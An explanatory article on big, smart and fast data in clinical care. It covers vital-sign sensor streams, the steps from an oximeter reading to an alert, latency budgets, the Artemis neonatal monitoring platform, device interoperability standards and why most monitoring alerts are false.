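# Big, smart and fast data in healthcare: sensor streams, clinical decisions and automated treatment

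## What do big, smart and fast data mean in clinical care?

Writers on healthcare now use the computer industry terms big data, smart data and fast data for the measurements that hospitals and patients collect. Big data is too large, fast or varied for people or ordinary databases to handle. Smart data is data that people or software have cleaned, combined and analysed until it is relevant to a particular decision. Fast data is data that software analyses as it arrives, early enough to change how someone responds.

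Much of this data begins as vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen). On an ordinary ward, a nurse measures these every few hours. In intensive care, electrodes and probes measure most of them continuously, and a bedside monitor shows the numbers beside the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. A continuous, time-stamped series of measurements is called a sensor stream. Wristbands, skin patches and implants now produce sensor streams outside intensive care. The devices that send these streams over a network, and sometimes receive commands back, make up the clinical Internet of Things (IoT).

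Turcu and Turcu (2017), in *Improving the quality of healthcare through Internet of Things*, discuss big, smart and fast data together. Connected devices produce huge volumes of data. Machine learning, meaning software that finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, adds an "intelligence layer" that turns this big data into smart data. The two researchers call for fast data for patients who need a recommendation at once. In heart disease, for example, doctors might make predictions from a patient's measurements and step in before a heart attack.

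The same data can be big, smart and fast, as a single hospital reading shows. At 02:14 a probe on a patient's finger registers an oxygen saturation of 89%. The reading is one of thousands taken that night, more than any nurse could look through, so it is part of big data. Software then checks whether the probe has slipped, looks at the breathing rate, and compares 89% with the patient's usual level, since some people with chronic lung disease live at about that figure. If the result is a justified statement that this patient is getting worse, the data has become smart. The data is also fast if the statement reaches a nurse at 02:16, but if it arrives only at the 07:00 handover, the data is still smart but no longer fast.

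Big, smart and fast are properties of one process, and a process can have any of them without the others. A monitor that sounds an alarm ten seconds after a probe falls off is fast but not smart. Until somebody analyses them, ten years of stored intensive-care recordings are just big. A single finger-prick glucose reading that prompts a person with diabetes to eat is smart and fast but not big.

Acting on data quickly can conflict with checking it first. Raghupathi and Raghupathi (2014), in *Big data analytics in healthcare*, point out that high speed and growing variety make data harder to clean before it is used. Software that waits two minutes to see whether a low reading persists will ignore many false readings from slipped probes, but it will also report every real drop two minutes late.

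### Where the labels came from

The usual account of big data goes back to a February 2001 research note by Doug Laney, then an analyst at the consultancy Meta Group, which Laney (2012) reprinted in *Deja VVVu*. The note is about online commerce. Web shops could collect up to ten times as much data about a transaction as before (volume), customers expected quicker responses (velocity), and company systems held data in incompatible formats (variety). The note does not mention patients or use the phrase "big data", but its advice on velocity suits hospitals well. It recommends matching the delay in the data to the pace of the decision, rather than assuming that everything must be near real-time.

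Other writers added more Vs. Raghupathi and Raghupathi include veracity, meaning that data and results are free of error, but admit that this is still a goal. Aziz, Chalup and Juniper (2019) report variability and value as further additions in *Big Data in IoT Systems*, and Batko and Ślęzak (2022) list seven Vs, including visualization, in *The use of Big Data Analytics in healthcare*. Laney accepts that such qualities matter but denies that they define big data. He seems right about the definition, though veracity probably matters more to a clinician than the original three Vs.

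The term "big data" is used loosely. Batko and Ślęzak found that authors use it for large datasets, the tools that handle them, and a cultural phenomenon. *Big Data's Role in Precision Public Health* quotes the US standards institute NIST, which defines big data as extensive datasets that need a "scalable architecture", roughly a system that can grow with the data. *Benefits and challenges of Big Data in healthcare* repeats the consultancy McKinsey's definition, which is datasets too large for typical database software. Both definitions depend on the technology available, so a dataset can stop counting as big data when a hospital upgrades its servers.

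"Smart data" has had at least three technical meanings. *Semantic Web Goals*, a 2004 talk from W3C, the web standards body, used the phrase for data that carries its own description. Other software can do little with a bare "38.4", but it can combine the reading with the rest of the record if a label states that it is a temperature in degrees Celsius, from a named patient at a stated time. *Transforming Big Data into Smart Data* (Sheth, 2014) shifted the emphasis to extracting value from varied data. In *Enabling Smart Data* (2017), data needs only to be integrated and stripped of noise to count as smart.

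These accounts disagree about how to make data smart. Turcu and Turcu held that machine learning makes data smart, while Sheth argued for going beyond the usual reliance on machine learning by using descriptions of the data and formal knowledge about its subject. This matters in practice because a model can find a pattern in heart rates even if nothing in the system represents what a heart rate is or why a new drug might raise it.

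The fullest clinical version comes from Sheth, Jaimini and Yip (2018), in *How Will the Internet of Things Enable Augmented Personalized Health?*, who start from the observation that patients cannot interpret the data from their devices and clinicians have no time to look at it. They propose three operations:

- Contextualization interprets a reading in the light of other knowledge. A heart rate above 100 during sleep means one thing in general and may mean another in a child who has just started an asthma medicine.
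- Abstraction turns raw values into a category that bears on action. The same step count is hard exercise for one person and light exercise for another, depending on age, weight and health.
- Personalization fits the plan to the patient. A low dose of a reliever inhaler may be enough for one patient in autumn and too little for another in spring.

Sheth and colleagues concede that the second operation is difficult, because what is normal varies by person, place and time. *Semantic Intelligence in Big Data Applications* (2021) defines smart data more briefly as the part of big data "that is actionable and makes sense". This definition leaves open who decides what makes sense.

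Businesses also used the term "smart data". FICO's blog post *When Big Data is Passé* reported a poll in which readers of the website KDnuggets voted on the most likely successor to the term "big data". "Smart data" came first with 29% of the vote, and the post noted that several companies and products already had the words in their names.

The term "fast data" appeared in 2012 in a trade blog and a technical paper. That April, Baer (2012), an analyst at the research firm Ovum, called velocity the neglected V of big data and defined fast data as processes that need lower latency (delay) than disk storage allows. Baer acknowledged that Wall Street firms had long analysed market feeds as they came in, but cheaper computer memory was now making the method affordable for others. An Oracle marketing paper credits Baer with coining the term.

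In August of that year, *Muppet* (Lam, Liu and colleagues, 2012) described software for fast data built at the start-up Kosmix and at WalmartLabs. The paper listed sensor streams among its examples, although the applications it reported followed Twitter and shop check-ins. MapReduce, then a popular way of spreading a large computation over many machines, works on a fixed snapshot of data, but a stream has no end and keeps flowing while a broken program restarts. Muppet therefore kept a running summary, called a slate, for each item it followed and updated it with each new event. The same approach carries over to medicine, where a slate for a hospital patient might hold the latest heart rate, the average over ten minutes and the time of the last reading.

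Software vendors took up the label quickly. TIBCO's *Big Data Streaming Analytics and the New Physics of Fast Data* advertises the "most complete Fast Data stack". Michele Goetz of the research firm Forrester objected, in an interview with Reseller News, that how quickly people can get an insight and use it matters more than how quickly data is supplied. Goetz's version is better for clinical care because Baer's definition compares speed with that of a disk drive, while clinicians need speed relative to the course of the illness. A dangerous heart rhythm leaves clinicians seconds to act, while many ward patients deteriorate over hours and the progression from prediabetes to diabetes takes months or years.

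### Records, scores and the people who respond

Hospitals have to combine sensor data with their other records about a patient. *How can Big Data Analytics Support People-Centred and Integrated Health Services* distinguishes the electronic medical record, which belongs to one site, from the electronic health record, which spans institutions. Both draw on several source systems. Software can easily read fixed fields, such as a date of birth or a billing code. Much of the rest is prose because, as Raghupathi and Raghupathi explain, doctors and nurses find it easier to write notes in ordinary language than to fill in coded fields.

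An early warning score condenses part of a patient's record into one number that estimates the risk of deterioration. In the simplest scores, each vital sign scores points according to how far it is from the normal range, and a nurse adds them up by hand or a computer does it. In Britain's National Early Warning Score, a breathing rate of 12 to 20 a minute scores zero and a rate of 25 or more scores three. These points scores are a simple form of smart data. Newer scores may use machine learning and include laboratory results. When the total passes a threshold, hospital rules typically require the nurse to call for help, which in many hospitals comes from a rapid response team that assesses ward patients who may be deteriorating.

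Some systems advise, for example by producing a score, while others act. Turcu and Turcu collected definitions of the IoT that differ on whether its devices act. One, from the engineers' association IEEE, covers items that have sensors and an internet connection. Another covers "sensing and actuating devices", where an actuator is a part that carries out an action, such as the motor in an insulin pump. A closed loop is a system that repeatedly measures, decides and adjusts treatment without a person approving each step.

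Sheth and colleagues generally want technology to give advice that helps patients keep to the care plan their physician has set, not to make clinical decisions that change the plan. *Data-driven healthcare* instead looks at three examples in which its authors expect technology to make decisions with little or no human intervention.

What "fast" involves depends on whether a system advises staff or controls treatment itself. In medicine, latency is the time from a change in the patient to the output or action that follows. When a system only advises, the time to action includes a nurse noticing the message, believing it and walking to the bed, and a faster computer shortens none of those steps. In a closed loop, the machine can respond within its own cycle, but nobody can catch a wrong reading before it affects treatment.

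### How much data one ward produces

Simple arithmetic suggests that the quantity of data is not the main problem, at least for a single ward, although writers on health technology often present it that way. A patient might wear a sensor for 48 hours that reports three vital signs every 15 seconds, the interval in one ward trial. The table compares the amount of data this would produce with the amounts from ordinary nursing checks and from one channel of ECG.

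| Measurement | Calculation | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Three vital signs every four hours, for 48 hours | 3 × 12 | 36 |
| Three vital signs every 15 seconds, for 48 hours | 3 × 4 × 60 × 48 | 34,560 |
| One ECG channel at 250 samples a second, for 24 hours | 250 × 86,400 | 21,600,000 |

At two bytes a sample, the day of ECG takes about 43 megabytes. Thirty beds with one channel each would produce 1.3 gigabytes a day, or a little under 500 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk drive. The 34,560 vital signs would take about 70 kilobytes before time stamps and labels.

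*A Survey of Benchmarks to Evaluate Data Analytics for Smart-\* Applications* (2019) states that vital signs taken once a minute produce up to 2 gigabytes of data per patient per month. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so this is about 46 kilobytes per minute, thousands of times what a handful of numbers requires. The figure would be reasonable for continuous waveforms, since one ECG channel produces 1.3 gigabytes in the same month.

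Waveforms take up far more space than the rest of the record. *Machine Learning-Powered Smart Healthcare Systems in the Era of Big Data* (Rani, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) puts records and medical images together at roughly 80 megabytes per patient per year. One ECG channel produces more than that within two days. Raghupathi and Raghupathi cite an estimate of 26.5 to 44 petabytes (millions of gigabytes) for the health network Kaiser Permanente, or about 3 to 5 gigabytes for each of its 9 million members. Storage and computing capacity are constraints at that scale, and the systems that handle them are covered under the question of how a reading becomes an alert.

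Varied data can be hard to use even when there is very little of it. Sheth and colleagues described a trial in 200 asthma patients that gathered an average of 124 readings a day from each: 96 from an indoor air monitor, 24 from a Fitbit wristband, two from a device that measures how hard the child can breathe out, and two from questions on a tablet. They called this a vast amount of data and a big data challenge, although one ECG channel produces 124 values in half a second. The difficulty was combining air quality, activity, lung function and the child's answers into a single account of the child's asthma, which more storage would not have made easier.

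On the ward, attention is scarce. A nurse who spent one second on each of those 34,560 values would need 9.6 hours for one patient. Eight patients would take 77 hours, although the data covers only 48. The nurse also wouldn't learn 960 times as much as from the 36 manual values, because a heart rate usually differs little from the one 15 seconds before. The main benefit of the extra readings is that they can show a change sooner. If a patient starts to deteriorate just after a four-hourly check, the next scheduled measurement is almost four hours away, but a sensor could register the change within a minute. Someone or something still has to recognise that change among all the uneventful readings. For a single ward, interpretation and timing are therefore the main difficulty far more often than storage.

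### Two systems called "real-time"

"Real-time" has no fixed meaning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Real-Time*, a blog post by the database vendor SingleStore, notes that the acceptable delay differs between industries and even between organisations. In hospitals, the term covers two quite different designs.

Some monitoring software reads signals directly from a device, such as the ECG waveform or the stream of saturation values from a finger probe. Other software recalculates an early warning score from the charted record each time a nurse enters vital signs or the laboratory files a result. It can compute the score in under a second, but the score may still lag hours behind changes in the patient's condition. For example, if a patient's breathing begins to quicken at 02:10, between rounds, and the nurse measures the rate at 06:00 and enters it at 06:20, the warning comes four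 hours and ten minutes after the change began. An extra check at 03:00 might shorten this delay, whereas a faster processor would make no difference.

Charted values still have some advantages over the raw stream. A nurse who charts a value has usually seen the patient, and can reposition a loose probe or repeat an odd measurement before recording it. Charting is slow partly because it includes these checks. Software that reads the device directly also receives artefacts from coughs, movement and slipped probes, and has to separate them from the physiological signal. The charted record also includes information that a finger probe cannot measure, such as blood results, diagnoses and the nurse's observation that the patient seems confused.

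In some hospitals, the monitor sends its readings to the record automatically, but they count only after a nurse confirms them. The time stamp may then refer to either the measurement or the confirmation. Calculating latency from the confirmation leaves out the wait for the nurse, which may be most of the delay on a busy night.

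## How does a sensor reading become an alert or an action?

A reading passes through about eleven steps between the finger probe and the nurse: measurement, time-stamping, transmission, buffering, artefact rejection, windowing, feature extraction, a model or rule, a threshold, routing, and a record of the response. Most add some delay, and several discard information that later steps cannot recover. The example here is again the oxygen saturation of 89% at 02:14.

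### Measurement and time-stamping

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger and calculates oxygen saturation from how much of each the blood absorbs. Some delay occurs before the sensor measures anything, because blood takes time to travel from the lungs to the hand. *In-Ear SpO2* compared a sensor in the ear canal with one on the index finger and found that a steep drop in saturation appeared, on average, 12.4 seconds later at the finger than in the ear.

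The oximeter then averages its values over several seconds. A long averaging time hides false dips from movement, but also hides short real ones. Vagedes, Bialkowski and colleagues (2014), in *A Conversion Formula for Comparing Pulse Oximeter Desaturation Rates*, measured the effect by reprocessing 170 hours of raw light signals from 12 preterm infants with seven averaging times. The results fitted a simple formula:

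D₂ = D₁ × (T₂ / T₁)^c

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of desaturations (drops below a chosen level) per hour with averaging times T₁ and T₂. The exponent c depends on the level and on how long a drop must last to count. For drops below 80%, however brief, c is about −1.08, so shortening the averaging time from 16 to 3 seconds raises the count from 10 an hour to 61. For drops of at least 30 seconds, c is about +0.33, and the same change cuts the count by about 43%, because longer averaging merges neighbouring short drops into ones long enough to count.

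The formula may not hold for other patients. It implies about 45% fewer drops below 90% when averaging time increases from 8 to 16 seconds, but *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia Monitored With Pulse Oximetry* found no significant difference in alarms between those settings at that limit in 20 infants with chronic lung disease. Although 20 infants are too few to rule out a difference, a hospital should probably check its own devices before relying on the formula.

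Next, the monitor attaches a time to the value, and this time is often wrong. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* (Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues, 2022) describes a camera and a records server whose clocks drifted apart by 140 parts per million, or 12 seconds a day. Many waveform files store only a start time and a sampling rate, so software works out the time of each sample by counting. One wearable sensor sold as taking 256 samples a second took 255.69, so after a day the counted time would be 105 seconds out.

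Such errors barely affect an alarm from a single device, but they matter when software combines data from several devices, for example to work out whether saturation fell before or after somebody changed the ventilator settings. Even one device can have two clocks. *Analysing multi-perspective patient-related data during laparoscopic gynaecology procedures* describes a Philips monitor that sends one time stamp to the nearest second and another in steps of 125 microseconds. The relation between the two has to be estimated by querying the monitor. Regular synchronisation with a master clock corrects drift, but the recorded time jumps slightly whenever a clock resets.

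### Transmission and buffering

A cable carries sensor data quickly and predictably but keeps the patient near the bed. Wireless links let patients walk around, but their delay varies with interference and network load. Goodwin and colleagues cite delays of up to 5 seconds for ECG and 8 seconds for the light signal used to measure oxygen saturation.

When a link fails, a buffer near the patient can hold the readings and send them in a burst once the link returns. Greco, Ritrovato and Xhafa (2019), in *An edge-stream computing infrastructure for real-time analysis of wearable sensors data*, put one on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. If the software treated the arrival time as the measurement time, a low value from ten minutes ago would look like a new emergency, so they sort messages by measurement time. Their system also discards any message that is late by more than a set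 limit. A longer limit gives more complete data but delays every result. The paper's evaluation measured processor and memory use, so it doesn't show what limit would suit patients.

### Batch or stream, and where to compute

Batch processing analyses stored readings together, whereas stream processing handles each one as it arrives. In *Deep Learning for IoT Big Data and Streaming Analytics* (2017), Mohammadi, Al-Fuqaha and colleagues accept several days for batch results but want stream results within a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds. *LifeStream* (2020) describes a stream engine built for signals that arrive at fixed intervals, such as monitor waveforms. Because the interval is fixed, software can calculate when the next sample is due and detect when it is missing.

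Hospitals need both methods because developers usually find a rule or train a model on stored data, then run it on live data. Hospitals must therefore store the data first. A newborn's monitor displays a heart rate every second, but charts typically keep one value an hour, according to *Real-Time and Retrospective Health-Analytics-as-a-Service*. The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) built a database called AtriumDB to keep the readings that charts leave out. *A practical approach to storage and retrieval of high-frequency physiological signals* reports that AtriumDB had been recording data from a 42-bed children's critical care unit since February 2016 and held over 720,000 patient-hours by the end of 2019.

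A rule can perform better on stored data than it will at the bedside. If a developer smooths each stored value using the readings before and after it, the test uses readings that a live system would not have yet. The live system would have to wait for those later readings or smooth the value without them.

Some systems compromise by dividing the stream into short batches. *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy* describes a relay that groups brain-wave samples into one-second batches, compresses them and sends them to a cloud service. Batching delays the first sample in each group by a second, which hardly matters for a message to a patient but would matter for a pacemaker.

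The software can run in three places:

- **On the device.** A result needs no network, and raw data can stay with the patient. Battery, memory and processing power limit the model, and the device usually knows only its own signals.
- **In the hospital.** A local server can combine several devices with laboratory results and keep working if the internet connection fails. The hospital has to buy, secure and repair it.
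- **In the cloud.** Large models and data from many wards are easier to handle, but data leaves the building and alerts depend on an outside link.

Reliability seems a better reason than speed to keep urgent alarms on the monitor and use the cloud for slower predictions and research. Writers on the IoT usually argue for computing near the sensor because it is faster, and Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of a car that has to recognise a pedestrian. Speed matters less in ward monitoring, where software may wait most of a minute to see whether a low saturation persists. A tenth of a second on the network makes no practical difference there, but an outage does. *From intensive care monitors to cloud environments* describes a cloud store that fits this division. It took in data from over 9,000 patients in two years and supported large retrospective analyses, while real-time prediction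 was still an opportunity.

### A sliding-window alert

Before applying a rule, software has to remove artefacts and decide how much recent data to consider. It can reject an oximeter reading that the device marks as poor quality, that is physically implausible, or that disappears within seconds. Strict filtering leaves gaps in the data and may remove the weak signal from a very ill patient with cold fingers.

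A sliding window covers a fixed stretch of recent time and moves forward with each reading. The software calculates features from the readings in the window, such as the lowest value, the average, the slope or the share of readings below a limit. The following algorithm uses the last of these. It assumes one reading per second, and all its settings are illustrative.

1. When a reading arrives, store it under its measurement time. If its quality is poor or its value is impossible, store it as missing.
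2. Once a second, examine the 60-second window that ended five seconds ago. The five seconds give late readings time to arrive.
3. Count the valid readings, n. If n is below 40, set the status to "unknown", leave any active alert on, and ask staff to check the probe if this lasts 30 seconds. Skip steps 4 and 5.
4. Otherwise, calculate p, the number of valid readings below 90% divided by n.
5. If p is at least 0.8 and no alert is active, send one. If p is 0.2 or less, end any active alert.
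6. If a reading arrives more than five seconds late, include it in any later window that still covers its measurement time. If no such window remains, keep it for the record only.

Suppose saturation drops suddenly from 94% to 89% and stays there. After 48 seconds, low readings make up 80% of the window, and the alert follows five seconds later. If a slipped probe gives false low readings for 20 seconds, they make up only 33% of the window and trigger no alert. The gap between the 80% and 20% thresholds stops the alert from switching on and off when a patient's saturation hovers around 90%.

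If the first ten seconds of the real drop are missing, the window has 50 valid readings and p reaches 0.8 after 50 seconds, only two seconds later than with complete data. Filling the gap by repeating the last value, 94%, would make the alert ten seconds later than with complete data. Repeating a low value could cause a false alert, because a single bad reading before a disconnection could fill most of a window. Treating missing data as missing is safer in both cases, but the designer must then specify what happens when too little data remains.

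Gaps in the data also affect how many alarms a hospital counts. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* (Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully, 2016) counted low readings on both sides of a gap as one alarm if the gap was under 60 seconds and as two if it was longer. A different cut-off would have given a different total for the same patients.

### Thresholds, trends and trained models

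Fixed thresholds are easy to explain, test and change at the bedside. Lansdowne and colleagues simulated them on 962 intensive care records. Moving from a 90% limit with a 15-second delay to an 88% limit with a 25-second delay removed 62% of alarms. They did not assess which of the removed alarms staff would have needed, so the risk of the change is less clear than the reduction in alarms.

A fixed limit also doesn't account for whether readings are rising or falling. A patient whose oxygen saturation falls from 97% to 91% over three hours never reaches a 90% limit, but a trend rule could flag the loss of two percentage points an hour. Trend rules need a longer window and a sensible baseline. They also need data on treatment, because saturation falls if a nurse turns down the oxygen supply, and may stay steady in a patient who is getting worse if a nurse turns it up.

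Trained classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. They suit patterns that are hard to define as limits, such as the shape of an ECG. SickKids developed one that monitors bedside ECGs for junctional ectopic tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm in children that clinicians without special training often miss. The hospital was running it in a silent trial, in which its results did not influence care. Labelling takes the most work, because an expert has to review many recordings of a rare condition.

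Greco and colleagues did not use labels. Their software predicts the next value in a stream and scores the actual value from 0 (fully predicted) to 1 (not predicted at all). Unusual values are not necessarily dangerous, however. A patient who gets out of bed for the first time in a week may score higher than one who is deteriorating slowly.

Pretrained models reduce the need for labels in another way. A developer first trains a large model on unlabelled recordings, often by hiding parts of a signal and having the model fill them in, and then adapts it to a particular task with far fewer labelled examples. Three recent models give an idea of the range:

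- PaPaGei, which Pillai, Spathis and colleagues presented in 2025, learned from 57,000 hours of the light signal that pulse oximeters and smartwatches use. It did better than competing models on at least 14 of 20 tasks.
- LSM-2, from researchers at Google in 2025, learned from 40 million hours of wearable data. It treats real gaps in the same way as the parts hidden during training, so nobody has to fill them in first.
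- SleepFM, which Thapa and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026, learned from 585,000 hours of overnight sleep recordings from about 65,000 people. It predicted the later risk of 130 conditions from one night's data.

LSM-2's approach to gaps is the most useful of these ideas for a live stream because sensors are routinely disconnected in hospitals. But the three models did well mostly on classification and long-term risk tasks, which does not show that a model can warn a nurse within a minute. Pretraining also does not shorten the window of data a model needs. For the saturation example, a fixed limit with a persistence rule is still a reasonable default, with a trend rule for slow decline. A trained model is more likely to be worth using on waveforms or combinations of signals.

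### Routing the alert and recording the response

A classifier usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alert. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false ones. A bedside alarm reaches whoever is nearby, but it can also wake the patient. A message to the assigned nurse's phone is quieter but goes unanswered if the nurse is scrubbing in for a procedure, so many designs forward an unanswered alert to a colleague after a set time. In a closed loop, the system sends its output to a pump or ventilator instead of alerting a person.

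People who receive an alert also need to know how to respond, and better prediction would not tell them. *The Honest Problem* (2026), an essay by a researcher who had published a model for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in newborns, states that nobody was using the model to care for any baby that spring. It adds that if you ask neonatologists how they respond when the score on an established heart-rate monitor climbs, "you'll get a different answer at every cot".

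Finally, the system should record when it sent the alert, who acknowledged it, what they did and which version of the rule was running. Automatic logs capture the times with little effort, but not why staff responded as they did. Asking nurses to enter a reason gives better data for improving the rule, but takes time away from patient care.

### A latency budget

A latency budget lists the delay at each step and the total. The one below compares a scheduled check every four hours with the sliding-window alert above. If a change begins at a random moment, the wait for the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 240 minutes, so the average is 120 minutes. Apart from that average and the 48 seconds calculated earlier, the figures are illustrative.

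| Step | Four-hourly check | Sensor stream |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next measurement | 120 min on average | Under 1 s |
| Blood reaches the finger and the oximeter averages | 15 s | 15 s |
| Transmission and allowance for late readings | None | 6 s |
| Low readings fill 80% of the window | None | 48 s |
| Computation and delivery to a phone | None | 4 s |
| Nurse notices and reaches the bed | None | 6 min |
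| Nurse assesses the patient and starts treatment | 3 min | 3 min |
| **Total** | **About 123 min** | **About 10 min** |

The stream flags the change after about 73 seconds, and people take the other nine minutes, or 88% of the total. Instant computation and delivery would save four seconds. Shortening the window to 20 seconds would save 32 seconds but trigger more alerts for brief, harmless drops. Halving the six minutes the nurse takes to reach the bed would save three minutes. If the nurse is busy with someone else for 20 minutes, the total rises to about 24 minutes.

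In about 3% of cases, the change begins less than seven minutes before a scheduled check, so the nurse on the round would start treatment before a nurse responding to the alert. The budget also assumes that the drop is sudden and lasting, and that nobody looks at the patient between rounds. Staff on real wards do, so the average gain is probably smaller than 113 minutes.

### Artemis

Artemis, a research platform for neonatal intensive care, combined nearly all of these steps in one working system. *Real-Time Analysis for Intensive Care* (Blount, Ebling and colleagues, 2010) describes its design and first months at SickKids, where it began running in August 2009. Researchers from IBM, the University of Ontario Institute of Technology (now Ontario Tech University) and the hospital hoped to detect infection and other complications in premature babies before the usual signs appeared.

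Artemis read ECG, heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation from the bedside monitors, and blood pressure where available. A small box converted each monitor's output for the hospital network, and IBM's stream software analysed the data while a database stored it. Results from the hospital's record and laboratory systems came from a copy that refreshed every 30 minutes, so that part of the real-time system's input could be half an hour old.

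The team tested Artemis with a simple rule that flagged a baby if, for the same 20 seconds, mean blood pressure in millimetres of mercury was below the baby's gestational age in weeks and oxygen saturation was below 85%. One module counted low saturation readings in a 20-second sliding window, another did the same for blood pressure, and a third combined the results. On six recorded five-minute segments, Artemis found both babies who met the rule and raised no alert for the other four. This confirmed that the program carried out the rule correctly but did not show that the rule predicted illness.

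The first infection rule needed seven streams, but in a real unit only four were always present, because staff disconnected sensors whenever care required it. The team rewrote the rule to run on those four and use the others when they were available. They also built a way to replace a rule while the system was running and to look up which version had applied to a given baby at a given time. Blount and colleagues call feeding new findings back into the rules a "closed-loop system", but this loop changed the software, not the treatment.

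By December 2009 the study had enrolled 19 infants, with at most four monitored at once. MIT Technology Review (2011) reported that two versions of an infection algorithm were on trial and that the researchers would judge them against the decisions of medical staff. In 2013, McGregor, James and colleagues, in *Real-time Multidimensional Temporal Analysis of Complex High Volume Physiological Data Streams*, described a score that Artemis calculated every second for babies in eight of the unit's 36 beds:

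- Level 1 required reduced heart rate variability, a slow heart rate or a downward drift in heart rate.
- Level 2 added a pause in breathing.
- Level 3 added low or falling saturation.
- Level 4 added low or falling blood pressure.

In the one case McGregor and colleagues present, higher scores became more frequent on 30 June and in the early hours of 1 July, before clinicians suspected an infection. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a display, so it cannot show how often the score rises in healthy babies, a question they left to other publications. A further weakness is that level 4, the top level, partly reflected the clinicians' own judgement, because blood pressure was streamed continuously only when a baby's condition already called for it.

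Later versions of Artemis moved to the cloud. From March to September 2018, it collected data from two other Ontario hospitals, McMaster Children's Hospital and Southlake Regional Health Centre. It was available 96.6% of the time at McMaster, with about seven days of downtime in seven months, and 99.7% at Southlake. It displayed nothing at the bedside during this stage. The Vector Institute's *Machine learning platform helps enable early diagnosis of life-threatening infection* (2019) still described what Artemis would do "once fully implemented". Ontario Tech University lists sepsis, apnoea, anaemia and an eye disease of prematurity among the conditions studied with Artemis.

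Artemis showed that software could analyse several streams from several babies as the data arrived, a decade before many hospitals considered it, but none of these accounts describes a baby whom staff treated sooner because of it. SickKids has since spread a different platform, AtriumDB, more widely, and it now runs at SickKids, CHU Sainte-Justine in Montréal and ten other sites. The rhythm detector described earlier was among the first models to use the shared system, and it too ran in silent mode at first.

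### Connecting devices from different makers

The Artemis team depended on a commercial product with cables and drivers for more than 450 types of device, because manufacturers used their own formats. Common standards would make most of that translation unnecessary. The main family of standards for hospital equipment is ISO/IEEE 11073 Service-oriented Device Connectivity (SDC). *Integrating machine-readable user interface requirements into open networked operating rooms* (Yilmaz, Stegemann and colleagues, 2025) explains its parts. One part lets devices find each other on a network and exchange messages safely. Another defines how a device describes its functions and current state. A third supplies shared codes, so that two manufacturers' oximeters label saturation in the same way. A fourth combines these parts and links them to the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to synchronise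 their clocks.

NTP can in principle synchronize clocks to within microseconds, but Goodwin and colleagues note that many medical devices do not support it. A hospital might therefore be unable to put readings from a modern monitor and an older ventilator in the right order.

The ISO/IEEE 11073 family of standards has a separate branch for home devices. *Implementation of ISO/IEEE 11073 PHD SpO2 and ECG Device Specializations* applies this branch to oximeters and ECG sensors that connect over Bluetooth.

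Shared formats do not ensure that devices belong to the same patient. *Safe and usable ensemble formation for networked medical devices* warns that wireless links can reach beyond one operating room, so staff might pair a pump or an operating table with the wrong control unit. Cables make that mistake harder to make, but they are a tripping hazard.

Standards for sharing measurements are also further along than those for acting on them. In 2025, Yilmaz and colleagues listed the SDC requirements for exchanging measurements as finished and those for alerts and external control of devices as drafts. IHE (2026), which turns health standards into specifications that manufacturers can test their products against, added an early version of the alert requirements to its device specification in its first 2026 release. IHE Europe scheduled a "dry run" of formal testing for March 2026 (*IHE Devices*,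 2026). A hospital that wants one maker's monitor to control another maker's pump will probably still need a custom arrangement between the two companies.

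## How many alerts are false, and what sets the number?

Most alerts from patient monitoring are false or need no action, mainly because software checks for deterioration far more often than patients deteriorate. Even a small error rate per check can then produce more false alerts than true ones. Researchers describe the accuracy of alerts with four measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of real events that a test detects.
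- Specificity is the share of tests that correctly come back negative when no event follows.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that a real event follows.
- AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

PPV depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which here means the share of tests that a real event follows:

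PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

AUROC measures how often a model scores a patient who deteriorates higher than one who does not, regardless of how common deterioration is on the ward. It also covers every threshold, including many that would send alerts for half the ward. A model can therefore rank patients well and still send mostly false alerts at the threshold a hospital uses.

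### The arithmetic for one ward

Suppose software tests each of 25 patients every 15 minutes, or 2,400 tests a day. If each test has a specificity of 99%, the software sends about 24 false alerts a day. If one patient a day deteriorates and the software catches 80% of such patients, it sends an average of 0.8 true alerts a day. Only about 3% of all alerts (0.8 out of 24.8) are then true.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the 80% detection rate throughout.

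| Ward and rule | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every 15 minutes, 99% specificity | 24 | 0.8 | 3% |
| Test every hour | 6 | 0.8 | 12% |
| 99.9% specificity | 2.4 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Five patients a day deteriorate | 24 | 4 | 14% |
| Two positives in a row, independent errors | 0.24 | 0.8 | 77% |
| Two positives in a row, half of false positives repeat | 12 | 0.8 | 6% |

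For half of all alerts to be true, the software could raise only 0.8 false alerts in 2,400 tests, a specificity of about 99.97%. Testing hourly removes three quarters of the false alerts but can delay a true one by up to an hour.

Requiring two consecutive positives appears to be the best remedy in the table only if errors are independent. The chance of two false positives in a row is then 1% of 1%, and false alerts fall to 0.24 a day. On a real ward, a probe that slipped at 02:00 is often still loose at 02:15, and a patient whose lung disease keeps saturation at 89% will fall below a 90% limit at every test. If half of all false positives repeat at the next test, 12 false alerts a day remain, 50 times the estimate for independent errors.

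The second test also delays every true alert by 15 minutes, which is far too slow for a dangerous heart rhythm. The rule can miss real events too. If a deteriorating patient has an 80% chance of testing positive each time, independently of the last result, both tests in any given pair have only a 64% chance of being positive. Repeating the test after one minute would shorten the delay but make the two readings more likely to share an error.

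### Six early warning scores compared

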